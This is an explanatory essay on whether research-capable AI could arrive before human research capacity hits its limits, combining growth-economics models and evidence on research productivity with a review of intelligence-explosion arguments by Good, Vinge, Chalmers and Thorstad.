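# Will transformative technology arrive before human research reaches its limits?

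## The question and the concepts behind it

New technology comes from research, which has so far needed people. The number of researchers, and the money and equipment available to them, grew for most of the last hundred years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on how far AI could speed up technology, uses an estimate that research effort grew 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. That pace cannot last, because the number of people is limited and only some of them can or will do research. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters have therefore asked whether some new technology, usually AI that can itself do research, will arrive in time to take over from human researchers.

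*Researcher capacity* is how much research people and their institutions can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of technology beyond which progress no longer depends on adding human researchers. The question is whether the world will reach such a threshold before researcher capacity reaches its limits. The answer depends a good deal on which limit and which threshold we mean.

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a shrinking population will lead to a pause in innovation lasting centuries. He reasons that the world innovates roughly in proportion to the size of its economy, and that falling fertility will bring population to a peak in perhaps thirty years, after which innovation will dwindle along with the economy. He expects rather less than sixty to ninety more years' worth of innovation before the pause.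 He considers human-level AI as a way to avoid it, meaning AI that can replace the missing people by doing nearly all the work people do at a comparable or lower cost.

Benjamin Todd sets a much closer deadline in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. AI has improved because companies keep adding chips and researchers, and he argues that neither can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. He expects that around 2028–2032, either AI systems will do enough of the research to keep progress going or progress will slow down. Hanson is writing about the whole economy over a lifetime and Todd about one industry over a few years, but both argue that progress depends on a growing input that will stop growing.

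### What researcher capacity consists of

Research capacity depends most obviously on headcount, which population limits directly. It also depends on output per researcher, which varies with talent, tools and institutions. Training time matters because a country that wants more researchers has to wait for them to grow up and study. Funding determines how many trained people work in research, and on what. Somebody also has to review results before others can safely build on them, and reviewers usually come from the same pool of people as researchers. Equipment can be a limit too. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list computing power for experiments among the things that could hold back AI research, and point out that training a single frontier model can take three months or more. Extra staff do not shorten that wait by much.

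These components can run out at different times, and people disagree about how far one can make up for another. A commenter on Hanson's post objected that with much better institutional support, innovation could rise even if population fell to a tenth of today's. Hanson thinks firms and governments have tried for a long time to promote innovation, without much success. The standard model of research can help in thinking about this dispute, though it combines most of the components into a single quantity, research effort.

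Researchers don't agree on how to measure that quantity. Chan and colleagues note that the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors counted dollars spent on research, including equipment as well as wages, while Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in a later analysis of AI, counted people who had published papers in the field.

### The idea production function

An *idea production function* is an equation linking the rate of technological progress to research effort and to the progress already made. The usual form is:

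A′/A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and A′ is how much it rises per year, so A′/A is its growth rate, g for short. S is research effort. θ (theta) is a constant for everything else that affects how fruitful research is, including good institutions.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the rate of progress changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 3/4, doubling them raises it by only about 68%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, follows economists in calling this the stepping-on-toes effect.

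The exponent β (beta) describes the fishing-out effect, in which researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work. If β is 3 and A doubles, the same researchers produce one eighth of the previous growth rate. *Research productivity*, the rate of progress divided by the effort that produces it, falls by the same factor.

Now ask what it takes for technology to grow at a constant rate. S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so that the gain from extra effort cancels the loss from harder ideas. If effort grows at a rate n, then S^λ grows at λ·n, and A^β grows at β·g. Setting the two equal gives:

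g = r · n, where r = λ/β

The ratio r, the *returns to research effort*, is the percentage growth in technology that 1% growth in effort sustains. Because θ has dropped out, better institutions raise the growth rate for a while and leave technology permanently higher than it would have been, but they do not change the long-run growth rate. This partly answers the reader who disagreed with Hanson, since a single reform, however good, cannot substitute for a workforce that keeps growing. A long series of reforms might, if each one added to the last.

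*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) draws on the case studies by Bloom and his co-authors, which point to a β of about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 3/4. Either way, r is roughly one third. If λ is 1, β is 3, and effort grows at 4% a year, close to the historical figure, then technology grows at about 1.3% a year.

Suppose effort stops growing but does not shrink. The researchers all stay at work, and the growth rate falls only because ideas keep getting harder. Each 1% rise in A takes β% off the growth rate, which in symbols is g′ = −β·g². Starting from an initial rate g0, the solution is:

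g(t) = g0 / (1 + β · g0 · t)

The growth rate halves after 1/(β·g0) years, which is 25 years here, or nearly 26 using the rounded 1.3%. The next halving takes another 50. Over a century technology reaches about 1.7 times its starting level, compared with 3.8 times if research effort had kept growing. Running out of new researchers would therefore probably slow progress gradually, and people living through the slowdown would find it hard to say when it began. A shrinking workforce is worse, because in Jones's model knowledge then approaches a fixed ceiling.

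### When technology supplies its own researchers

In all of this S comes from outside the equation, from births, schools and budgets. AI that can do research would change that. If software can do a researcher's job, then more efficient software means that the same chips can run more researchers. Ord writes the supply of AI labour as computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so with a fixed stock of chips S is proportional to A. Putting S = k·A into the idea production function, with k a constant, gives:

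A′/A = θ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Only A still changes on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and each advance raises the growth rate, while a smaller λ means each advance lowers it. λ is larger than β exactly when r is above 1, which is the condition Chan and colleagues use for whether fully automated research speeds itself up. If r is exactly 1, growth holds steady without new people or chips.

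With λ = 1 and β = 1/2, r is 2. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 41%, so the next doubling takes 71% as long as the last. With the economy-wide values, λ = 1 and β = 3, each doubling cuts the growth rate to a quarter of its previous value. With a fixed human workforce, it would fall to an eighth, so software researchers lessen the slowdown in this case but do not reverse it.

Progress from automated research does not have to fade when r is below 1, because people can keep adding chips. That would require more chip factories, but progress would no longer depend on having more people. If r is one third and the stock of chips grows by 10% a year, the AI workforce grows by 10% plus the growth rate of technology, and technology grows at a steady 5% a year.

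AI research could accelerate even though economy-wide data put r at one third. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, observes that the technology level, A, has no natural units. Comparing r with 1 is a valid test only if A measures something whose doubling also doubles the research workforce. Software efficiency plausibly meets this condition, but general productivity is much less likely to. Researchers have therefore estimated r for AI separately, and Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty.

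Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but otherwise differs from it. He warns against taking the extreme case literally. If r stayed above 1 forever, A would become infinite at a finite date, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Some physical limit would presumably stop the growth first, though possibly after a very large rise.

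### Weak links

Using a single quantity S implies that enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. According to the equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which few people who have worked in research would accept. Research consists of different tasks, and a surplus at one may not help with another. A *weak link* is a task that holds back the whole because other tasks cannot replace it.

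Todd gives the example of a software engineer who spends half the working week writing code and the other half deciding what to build and coordinating with colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, work that took ten hours now takes five and a half, so output rises by a factor of about 1.8. If coding took no time at all, output would still only double.

Economists express the same idea through the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as weak links when this elasticity is below 1. At an elasticity of one half, with two tasks done in amounts Y1 and Y2, their formula for total output reduces to:

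Y = 1 / (1/Y1 + 1/Y2)

When both tasks are at 1, output is 0.5. Raising the first task to 10 increases output to 0.91, a factor of 1.8, as in Todd's case. Raising it to a million still leaves output just below 1, the level of the unimproved second task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices at enormous speed but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

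Some historical evidence supports this picture. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 and had only kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. On this estimate, automating new tasks mattered far more than improving the machines that did the old ones. I would not rely on the exact percentage, because it comes from a preliminary draft and Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by querying a ChatGPT research tool, a step they call heroic.

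Weak links are less of a barrier than they first appear, because researchers can move to the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research output for the case where computing power is unlimited and people do only those tasks. At the elasticity he uses, 0.61, the ceiling is about six times the output of the human workforce alone when AI can do half the tasks, and more than 360 times when it can do 90%. Research output therefore depends heavily on how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks. Tadepalli also assumes that a researcher who used to write code is equally good at choosing hypotheses, which seems generous.

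### Three kinds of threshold

People who ask whether AI will arrive in time often mean different events by "arrive". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes this confusion over the term "recursive self-improvement". Some writers use it whenever AI helps to improve AI. Others reserve it for research that runs without human help, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Someone using the loosest definition can say that recursive self-improvement has already begun, while someone using the strictest can agree on all the facts and say that it may never happen.

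The oldest proposals set the threshold at a level of intelligence. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that such a machine would design better ones. This threshold leaves out cost, so a single superhuman machine that took a power station to run would meet Good's definition but might add very little to the world's research.

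Hanson's solution depends on reaching a threshold of replacement, where machines are cheap and capable enough to do the work of the people who are missing. The machines need not surpass anyone, and their number and price matter as much as their ability. Weak links make the threshold hard to reach, since the last few tasks that only people can do may hold up the rest. Reaching it would not guarantee acceleration either, because with r below 1 and no new chips, a fully automated research system would slow down in much the same way as a human one.

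The third kind is a feedback threshold, the point at which AI contributes enough to research for progress to keep speeding up. Tadepalli defines this *self-sustaining acceleration* with computing power and human labour held fixed, to separate the effect of feedback from that of more chips or staff. Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for an *intelligence explosion*, in which years of AI progress fit into months or less. It isn't sufficient, because progress could also speed up gently for decades.

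Feedback can begin before AI fully replaces human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every research task, but acceleration can still sustain itself if the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of research it gets out of each chip both grow fast enough. Feedback also does not require a machine of the kind Good described. Ord points out that models built on efficiency describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but the new ones are no cleverer than the first.

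## How close human research is to its limits

If each researcher achieves a little less every year, a country needs more of them to maintain its pace. Bloom, Jones and colleagues published the best-known measurements of this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the source of the β values above. They found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. How long it can keep doing this depends on how many more people could work in research and how good they would be at it.

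### Measuring the productivity of research

In most fields, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the yearly percentage growth of an outcome such as crop yields. In medicine, they counted new drugs or years of life saved. Many economic models of growth assume that research productivity stays constant, meaning that a fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant rate of progress.

Research effort is harder to measure. They estimated it by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. This method gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as they earn less.

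For the whole US economy, the measure of research results is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Between the 1930s and the years after 2000, research effort rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Almost all of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since slower growth in total factor productivity contributes less than a factor of two.

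An economy-wide figure could hide steady research productivity in individual industries. If the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, each product might have the same small number of people working on it as before, and they might be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied single technologies, and this table shows their results.

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Average change per year |
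|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | × 23 | ÷ 41 | −5.1% |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | × 18 | ÷ 18 | −6.8% |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | × 23 | ÷ 52 | −9.9% |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | × 5.3 | ÷ 12 | −6.2% |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 | +1.3% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | × 9 | ÷ 5 | −3.5% |
| All cancers, by publications | 1975–2006 | × 3.5 | ÷ 1.2 | −0.6% |
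| Breast cancer, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | × 16 | ÷ 23 | −10.1% |

The chip figures concern Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers, using patents to estimate how much of the conglomerates' research concerned semiconductors. Research effort rose 18-fold while the pace of doubling stayed the same. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending gave factors between 8 and 26. Counting Intel alone gave 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. The version of the paper published in 2020 keeps the factor of 18.

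Estimates of research productivity can depend heavily on which research is counted. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. If only research on better seeds is counted, research productivity fell steeply for all four crops. If research on pesticides and herbicides is also counted, productivity fell less for corn, soybeans and wheat, and rose for cotton.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of publications or clinical trials on a disease. Publications are a rough measure of effort, because scientists can split the same work into more papers. Each clinical trial on breast cancer corresponded to about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but less than one by 2006. Cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, before this decline,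 so ideas in a field can get easier to find for a while.

They also studied publicly traded firms, using growth in sales, market value or employment as a sign of successful research. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms, by around 10% a year on average. The main sample left out decades in which a firm shrank, which might have biased the result, but including those firms with their growth set at 1% barely changed it.

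Falling research productivity does not show that a field is nearly exhausted. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have some of the gentlest diminishing returns in the study. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so β, the ratio of the decline to the growth, is 0.2. For the whole economy, β is 3.4. With λ at 1, the returns to research effort, r, are therefore about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. Chip research became less productive so quickly because companies invested heavily in it and the technology advanced so far.

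### Objections to the measurements

Outside medicine, these results depend on measuring progress in percentages. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, treats this choice as central to the dispute over the paper. If a team of fixed size raised corn yields by the same number of bushels every year, many people would say it was finding ideas as easily as ever, but the percentage gain would shrink as yields rose. Bloom and colleagues concede that their title might have been more accurate as a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

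If a crop's yield doubles through equal yearly gains, its percentage growth rate halves. Measuring absolute gains instead of percentages therefore reduces the falls in research productivity for crops by a factor of about two, and most of those falls are much larger than that. In the whole economy, the level of total factor productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the same change reduces the fall from a factor of 41 to about 14. The number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold, so the number added each year per researcher rose enormously, and the fall for chips becomes a rise. Percentages are still the right unit for asking whether living standards can keep rising at a steady rate, which is what most economists want to know.

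*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. Bloom's measure compares research spending directly with growth. Fort and colleagues used 45 years of data on patenting by all US firms to test separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents still go with growth. Patents per unit of research input have increased. Firms whose patents grow faster still see faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship has stayed fairly steady. But the growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined. Fort and colleagues conclude that innovation contributes as much to firms' growth as it did four decades ago and that something else has weakened.

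Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms can file more for legal or strategic reasons. But their steady link to growth in output per worker makes them harder to dismiss as a measure of ideas. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention that established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research to protect their market position, which would lower measured research productivity even if good ideas were still as plentiful. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

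The disagreement affects whether replacing human researchers with machines would speed up growth. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is more and better researchers, which AI might supply. If Fort and colleagues are right, the obstacle lies somewhere between an idea and its effect on the economy, and could also hold back artificial researchers, however many there were.

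Citations provide another kind of evidence. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with an index of disruption. A work scores high if later authors cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on. Average scores had fallen for decades in every broad field. Vincent Holst and other critics traced much of the decline to references missing from the data. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest score, and such papers are more common in the older data. Park and his co-authors deny that this explains the decline.

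Even if Park and his co-authors are right, average disruptiveness is a poor measure of progress. It falls whenever scientists publish more minor papers, even if they publish just as many important ones. In Park's own data, the number of highly disruptive works each year is roughly constant. A constant number from a much larger workforce would fit Bloom and colleagues' account. If the critics are right instead, the economic measurements are unaffected, because they do not use citations.

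### Longer training and a less selective workforce

One explanation for the falling output of individual researchers is that they have more to learn. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2009; not Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom) argues that each generation of innovators faces a larger body of existing knowledge than the last. Innovators can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by mastering a narrower field, which means they need teams to do what one person once did alone.

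To test the idea, he assembled patent histories and the ages of 55,000 inventors. The age at first invention, the degree of specialisation and the size of teams had all risen substantially across a wide range of technologies. *Age and Great Invention* (Benjamin Jones, 2010) found a similar shift among Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, whose average age at the time of their achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century. They did not make up for the late start by staying productive for longer.

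Starting research later can explain only a small part of the fall in research productivity, by a factor of 41, that Bloom and colleagues measured. Someone who starts research at 24 and retires at 65 has 41 working years, and starting at 30 reduces that by 15%. If the burden of knowledge is the main reason for the fall, most of its effect must come from narrow expertise and the effort of coordinating teams, which are much harder to measure.

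However, the lost years may be unusually valuable. Yu, Marschke and colleagues studied 5.6 million biomedical articles published over three decades and found that the quality of a scientist's research declines throughout their career. This decline is easy to miss because more capable scientists publish for longer, so older authors are more capable on average.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, offer a different explanation. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people with the most talent for research were already doing it, the newcomers must be less able on average. They estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In the July 2026 version of their appendix, they put the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021.

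Nobody measured researchers' ability directly over those decades, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. Researchers who leave for other work earn less than those who stay, and graduates who move into research earn more than those who remain in other jobs. If people who switch are those for whom the choice was close, the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. The spread of earnings among researchers and other graduates has also widened, as one would expect if colleges had admitted people of more varied ability. Ekerdt and Wu combine these facts into an estimate using a model of who goes to college and who then chooses research.

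This fall in ability would stop once the share of people in research stopped rising. Bloom and colleagues treat the whole decline in research productivity as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find, but Ekerdt and Wu regard part of it as a temporary effect of that rise. Separating out this temporary effect raises their model's predicted long-run growth rate by a factor of 1.85, or half a percentage point a year. Multiplying an r of one third by the same factor gives about 0.6, which is still well below 1.

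Dividing research spending by graduates' pay should already correct for falling talent. But Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that if college expansion makes the average graduate less able, graduates' pay understates the cost of a researcher of constant quality. They got similar results using GDP per person instead.

Other evidence supports Ekerdt and Wu's estimate, though none of it is conclusive. American scientists and engineers in a survey cohort that began in 1997 had lower and more varied test scores than those in the 1979 cohort, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who obtained their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations, adjusted for the year of the patent, than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu admit that the burden of knowledge could also explain the decline in patent citations.

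Their estimate also depends heavily on the widening spread of earnings. Pay in the United States has become more unequal for many reasons, and the model would exaggerate the fall if it attributed to ability any inequality that has other causes. The direction of the effect seems more certain than the figure of one half.

### Growth that depended on a rising share

Between 1930 and 2015 the US population grew by a factor of about 2.6, while research effort grew by a factor of 23. Roughly speaking, the remaining factor of nine came from devoting a larger share of the economy to research, and that share can't rise forever.

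In 2014, John Fernald and Charles Jones used growth accounting, a method that divides past growth among its causes, to study US output per person. They attributed more than three quarters of its growth since 1950 to rising education and a rising share of people doing research. According to Ekerdt and Wu, Fernald and Jones argue that developed countries have been in a long transition, and that growth during a transition is a poor guide to growth afterward.

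The equation g = r · n gives a rough estimate of how far productivity growth would fall if the share devoted to research stopped rising. If effort grew only with population, at the 1.1% a year of the same period, productivity growth would fall over decades to about 0.4% a year, less than a third of what the historical growth in effort sustains. The slower population growth that demographers now project would reduce it further.

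Education has a similar limit. At some point, the working time lost to another year of school outweighs the benefit. And once most young people who could benefit from a degree have one, colleges cannot keep expanding at their old pace.

Ekerdt and Wu show how closely the growth of research has depended on the expansion of higher education. In 18 developed countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany, the number of researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010 because more people were educated. The share of graduates working in research fell over the same period, to about four fifths of its 1980 level.

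### How many more researchers there could be

Most of the world supplies few researchers, so humanity could keep adding them even after the United States reached its limits. UNESCO counted nearly 9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, with about a fifth in China and a sixth in the United States. That was about 0.12% of the world's population, compared with about 0.44% of Americans. If every country reached the American share, the world would have nearly four times as many researchers.

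China had more researchers than the United States, but their share of its population was only slightly above the world average, so a large part of the reserve of potential researchers was in China. It has continued to expand its research workforce since then, which has used up some of that reserve. India and Africa have much more room to expand theirs.

Women made up about a third of researchers in UNESCO's figures, so raising their number to match men's would add about another third to the total. The two increases overlap, because some countries would reach the American share by employing more women, so together they might multiply the workforce by four or five.

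If research effort has to double every 13 years, a fourfold increase would last 26 years and a fivefold increase about 30. This is a rough estimate, since it applies an American figure to the whole world and assumes that every country succeeds. It also leaves out further population growth and the years all this training would take.

The quality of the new researchers could raise or lower the estimate. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, researchers' average ability was falling during the period that the 13-year figure comes from, so the figure already allows for that decline. A country that has never given most of its people a scientific education still has potential researchers as talented as any now working, and recruiting them could do more for progress than the last round of American expansion did. But they would need good schools and laboratories, which take a long time to build.

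Wealthy countries also have many graduates who don't work in research. In the 18 countries Ekerdt and Wu studied, fewer than 3% of graduates worked in research in 2010. Higher pay would attract some of the others. But research competes with medicine, business and engineering for the same people, and many of them chose those careers because they were better at them than at research.

### Funding, training and peer review

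Having more potential researchers helps little unless someone trains them, pays them and checks their work. American universities spend about $100 billion a year on research. Governments and donors could spend much more, but they can also cut funding quickly, and a laboratory that loses its staff may take years to recover.

A recent dispute concerns a US tax on the investment income of wealthy universities. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* (2026) compares applicants to MIT's economics PhD programme who went on to train at different schools. MIT's admissions committee had ranked them, so the comparison can adjust for much of the difference in their initial promise. Graduates of eight elite schools still produced 60–75% more publications, weighted by impact, than comparable graduates of other American schools.

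If the tax led those schools to admit fewer students, the people turned away would therefore produce less research elsewhere. The result also suggests that doubling the number of PhD places would not double a country's research capacity, since the new places would probably not be at the best departments. But the result covers only one discipline, and laboratory sciences may differ.

Expansion can also lower the average standard of entrants. Ekerdt and Wu cite work by Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato on Denmark, where a 2002 policy increased PhD enrolment and the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially. The extra students may still have been worth training, but each probably added less than the average student had before, which is the usual pattern of diminishing returns.

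The work of peer review grows with the number of papers rather than the number of people qualified to judge them. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in AI research, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, over twice as many as in 2020, and accepted about a quarter of them. Suppose each submission needs three reviews and every rejected paper is resubmitted until it is accepted, with the same chance of success each time. An accepted paper then goes through four rounds on average and needs twelve reviews. If every paper has only one author, that author has to write twelve reviews per publication to replace the ones the paper used. A team of four can share this work, but each member still has to write three reviews.

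Conferences can respond by asking for fewer reviews, using less experienced reviewers or rejecting more papers without a full review. These measures clear the queue but make reviewing somewhat less reliable, and researchers who build on bad results waste effort. AI systems that write papers would make the queue longer unless they could also review papers reliably.

### What policy can change

Population size is the firmest of these limits, at least over a few decades, because even a sudden rise in births would take more than twenty years to produce a new researcher. No government can remove the fishing-out effect either, although better instruments can open up fields where easy discoveries remain. Such openings do not last, as the rise and fall of productivity in cancer research illustrates.

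Governments have much more influence over who becomes a researcher. They can pay for schooling in places where talented children now leave early, make it easier for scientists to migrate to good laboratories, and remove barriers that keep women out of research careers. According to Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, research subsidies achieve less when the most able people already work in research, and education subsidies can make research subsidies more effective. This is because research funding mainly raises demand for researchers, while education can increase the number of people capable of doing the work.

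Funding agencies could also give researchers independence earlier, which would recover some of the productive years lost to long training. Yu and colleagues advise care, because many weaker researchers leave over time, so young researchers are less able on average than older ones. An agency that moved money towards the young without selecting carefully might gain from their age but lose from their lower average ability.

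Even large reforms would delay the limits of human research for only a limited time. If better funding, earlier independence and faster review made every researcher 50% more productive, that would offset less than eight years of the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured for the US economy. Drawing on the world's unused talent could offset a few decades of it. If Fort and colleagues are right that ideas have not become harder to find, human research has longer before it reaches its limits, and reforms that help firms turn ideas into growth would do more good than a larger research workforce.

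## A machine more intelligent than its designers: Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Better schooling, funding and migration policy could postpone the limits of human research by a few decades. I. J. Good thought people could escape those limits altogether by building one ultraintelligent machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected this machine to start a chain of ever better designs, which he called an "intelligence explosion".

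Good (1959) had given a shorter version of the argument six years earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he expected the explosion to begin once a machine was "good enough" to design an even better one. Much of the later debate is about how good a machine has to be to do this.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the argument into three premises:

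1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

By "soon" he means within decades, and he allows that a disaster or a decision to stop could break the sequence at any point.

He supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should eventually manage it too. The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI with a method they can improve to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds all the time, but nobody can make cleverer children by getting better at it. With machine learning, however, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run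 it for longer. If the first human-level AI comes from a method like that, a somewhat better one should follow.

The third premise needs more than a machine slightly better than its designers. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. It can design something they could not, but its successor might be only 5% better, and the next only 2.5% better, with the gain halving each time. Every machine would be more intelligent than the one before, but none would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who built the first. If each machine were instead 10% better than the last, the 49th would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as those people.

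These two cases differ in whether an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls the assumption that it does the proportionality thesis. If every generation takes equally long to design and the stock of chips is fixed, the thesis means that the returns to research effort, r, are at least 1. Good took the thesis for granted, and Chalmers considers it the most promising part of the argument to attack.

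Good also compares the machine with any one person, however clever, but thousands of people contribute to a modern computer or AI system. To outdo its designers as a group, the machine would have to be far more intelligent than any of them, or cheap enough for someone to run thousands of copies.

In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated how fast the explosion could be. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, as the designers experience it. Once AI systems do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. Physical limits would stop this at some point, as Chalmers accepts. The calculation also ignores the time needed for anything other than thinking, such as building factories.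 As the designers got faster, they would spend a growing share of their time waiting for that work to finish.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given a good reason to believe the proportionality thesis over many generations of machines. Chalmers supports it by claiming that Alan Turing's fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the advantage was small, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

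He also argues that the fishing-out effect depends on the problem, not on who works on it, so artificial researchers would face it too. He is right, but automated research can still speed itself up if r is above 1.

Another of his arguments is weaker than it looks because it relies on a logarithmic rating scale. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and he takes this as evidence that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Chalmers warns that any argument of this kind can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. The useful measure for this argument is how much research a machine can do.

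### Vinge's four routes

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known name. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, uses "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes existing models of the future useless. He describes four ways to get there:

- Engineers could build a computer with superhuman intelligence.
- A large computer network, together with its users, could "wake up" as a superhuman mind.
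- The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists could improve the human brain.

Every route except the biological one depends heavily on better hardware. Vinge based his forecast mostly on the steady improvement of hardware, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this "within thirty years" for thirty years.

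He was unsure how much hardware a mind requires. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computation than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles in power every two years, closing the smaller gap takes about 20 years and closing the larger one takes about 66.

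If the larger figure was right, Vinge thought the singularity might never happen. Each generation of hardware is more complicated to design than the last. If engineers could not automate the design work, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, long before it could support a mind. People would be left with very powerful computers that they could not improve. He compared this to the "golden age" that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969, a comfortable era in which progress has ended. Stent had said that greater-than-human intelligence would overturn his prediction. So Vinge recognized in 1993 that human designers might run out of capacity before they reached the threshold.

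Part of his warning came true when processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly around 2005, though the main cause was heat, not design complexity. Manufacturers responded by putting more processors on each chip, which suited neural networks very well, and design software took over much of the detailed layout. Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a guess that has proved much more accurate than his dates.

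Vinge thought the easiest route might be to strengthen human intelligence with computers, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He recommended portable access to computer networks, software for group work, and chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. All of these now exist. It is hard to say what would count as success, since a billion people with smartphones are in some ways already a network with superhuman abilities. Chess suggests that the advantage of combining people with computers may not last. Such teams could beat computers alone in the 2000s, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little.

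### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Unlike Good and Vinge, who both expected a break with the past, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a very old trend to continue. In a 2001 essay and his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argues that technological progress is exponential because people use each generation of technology to create the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

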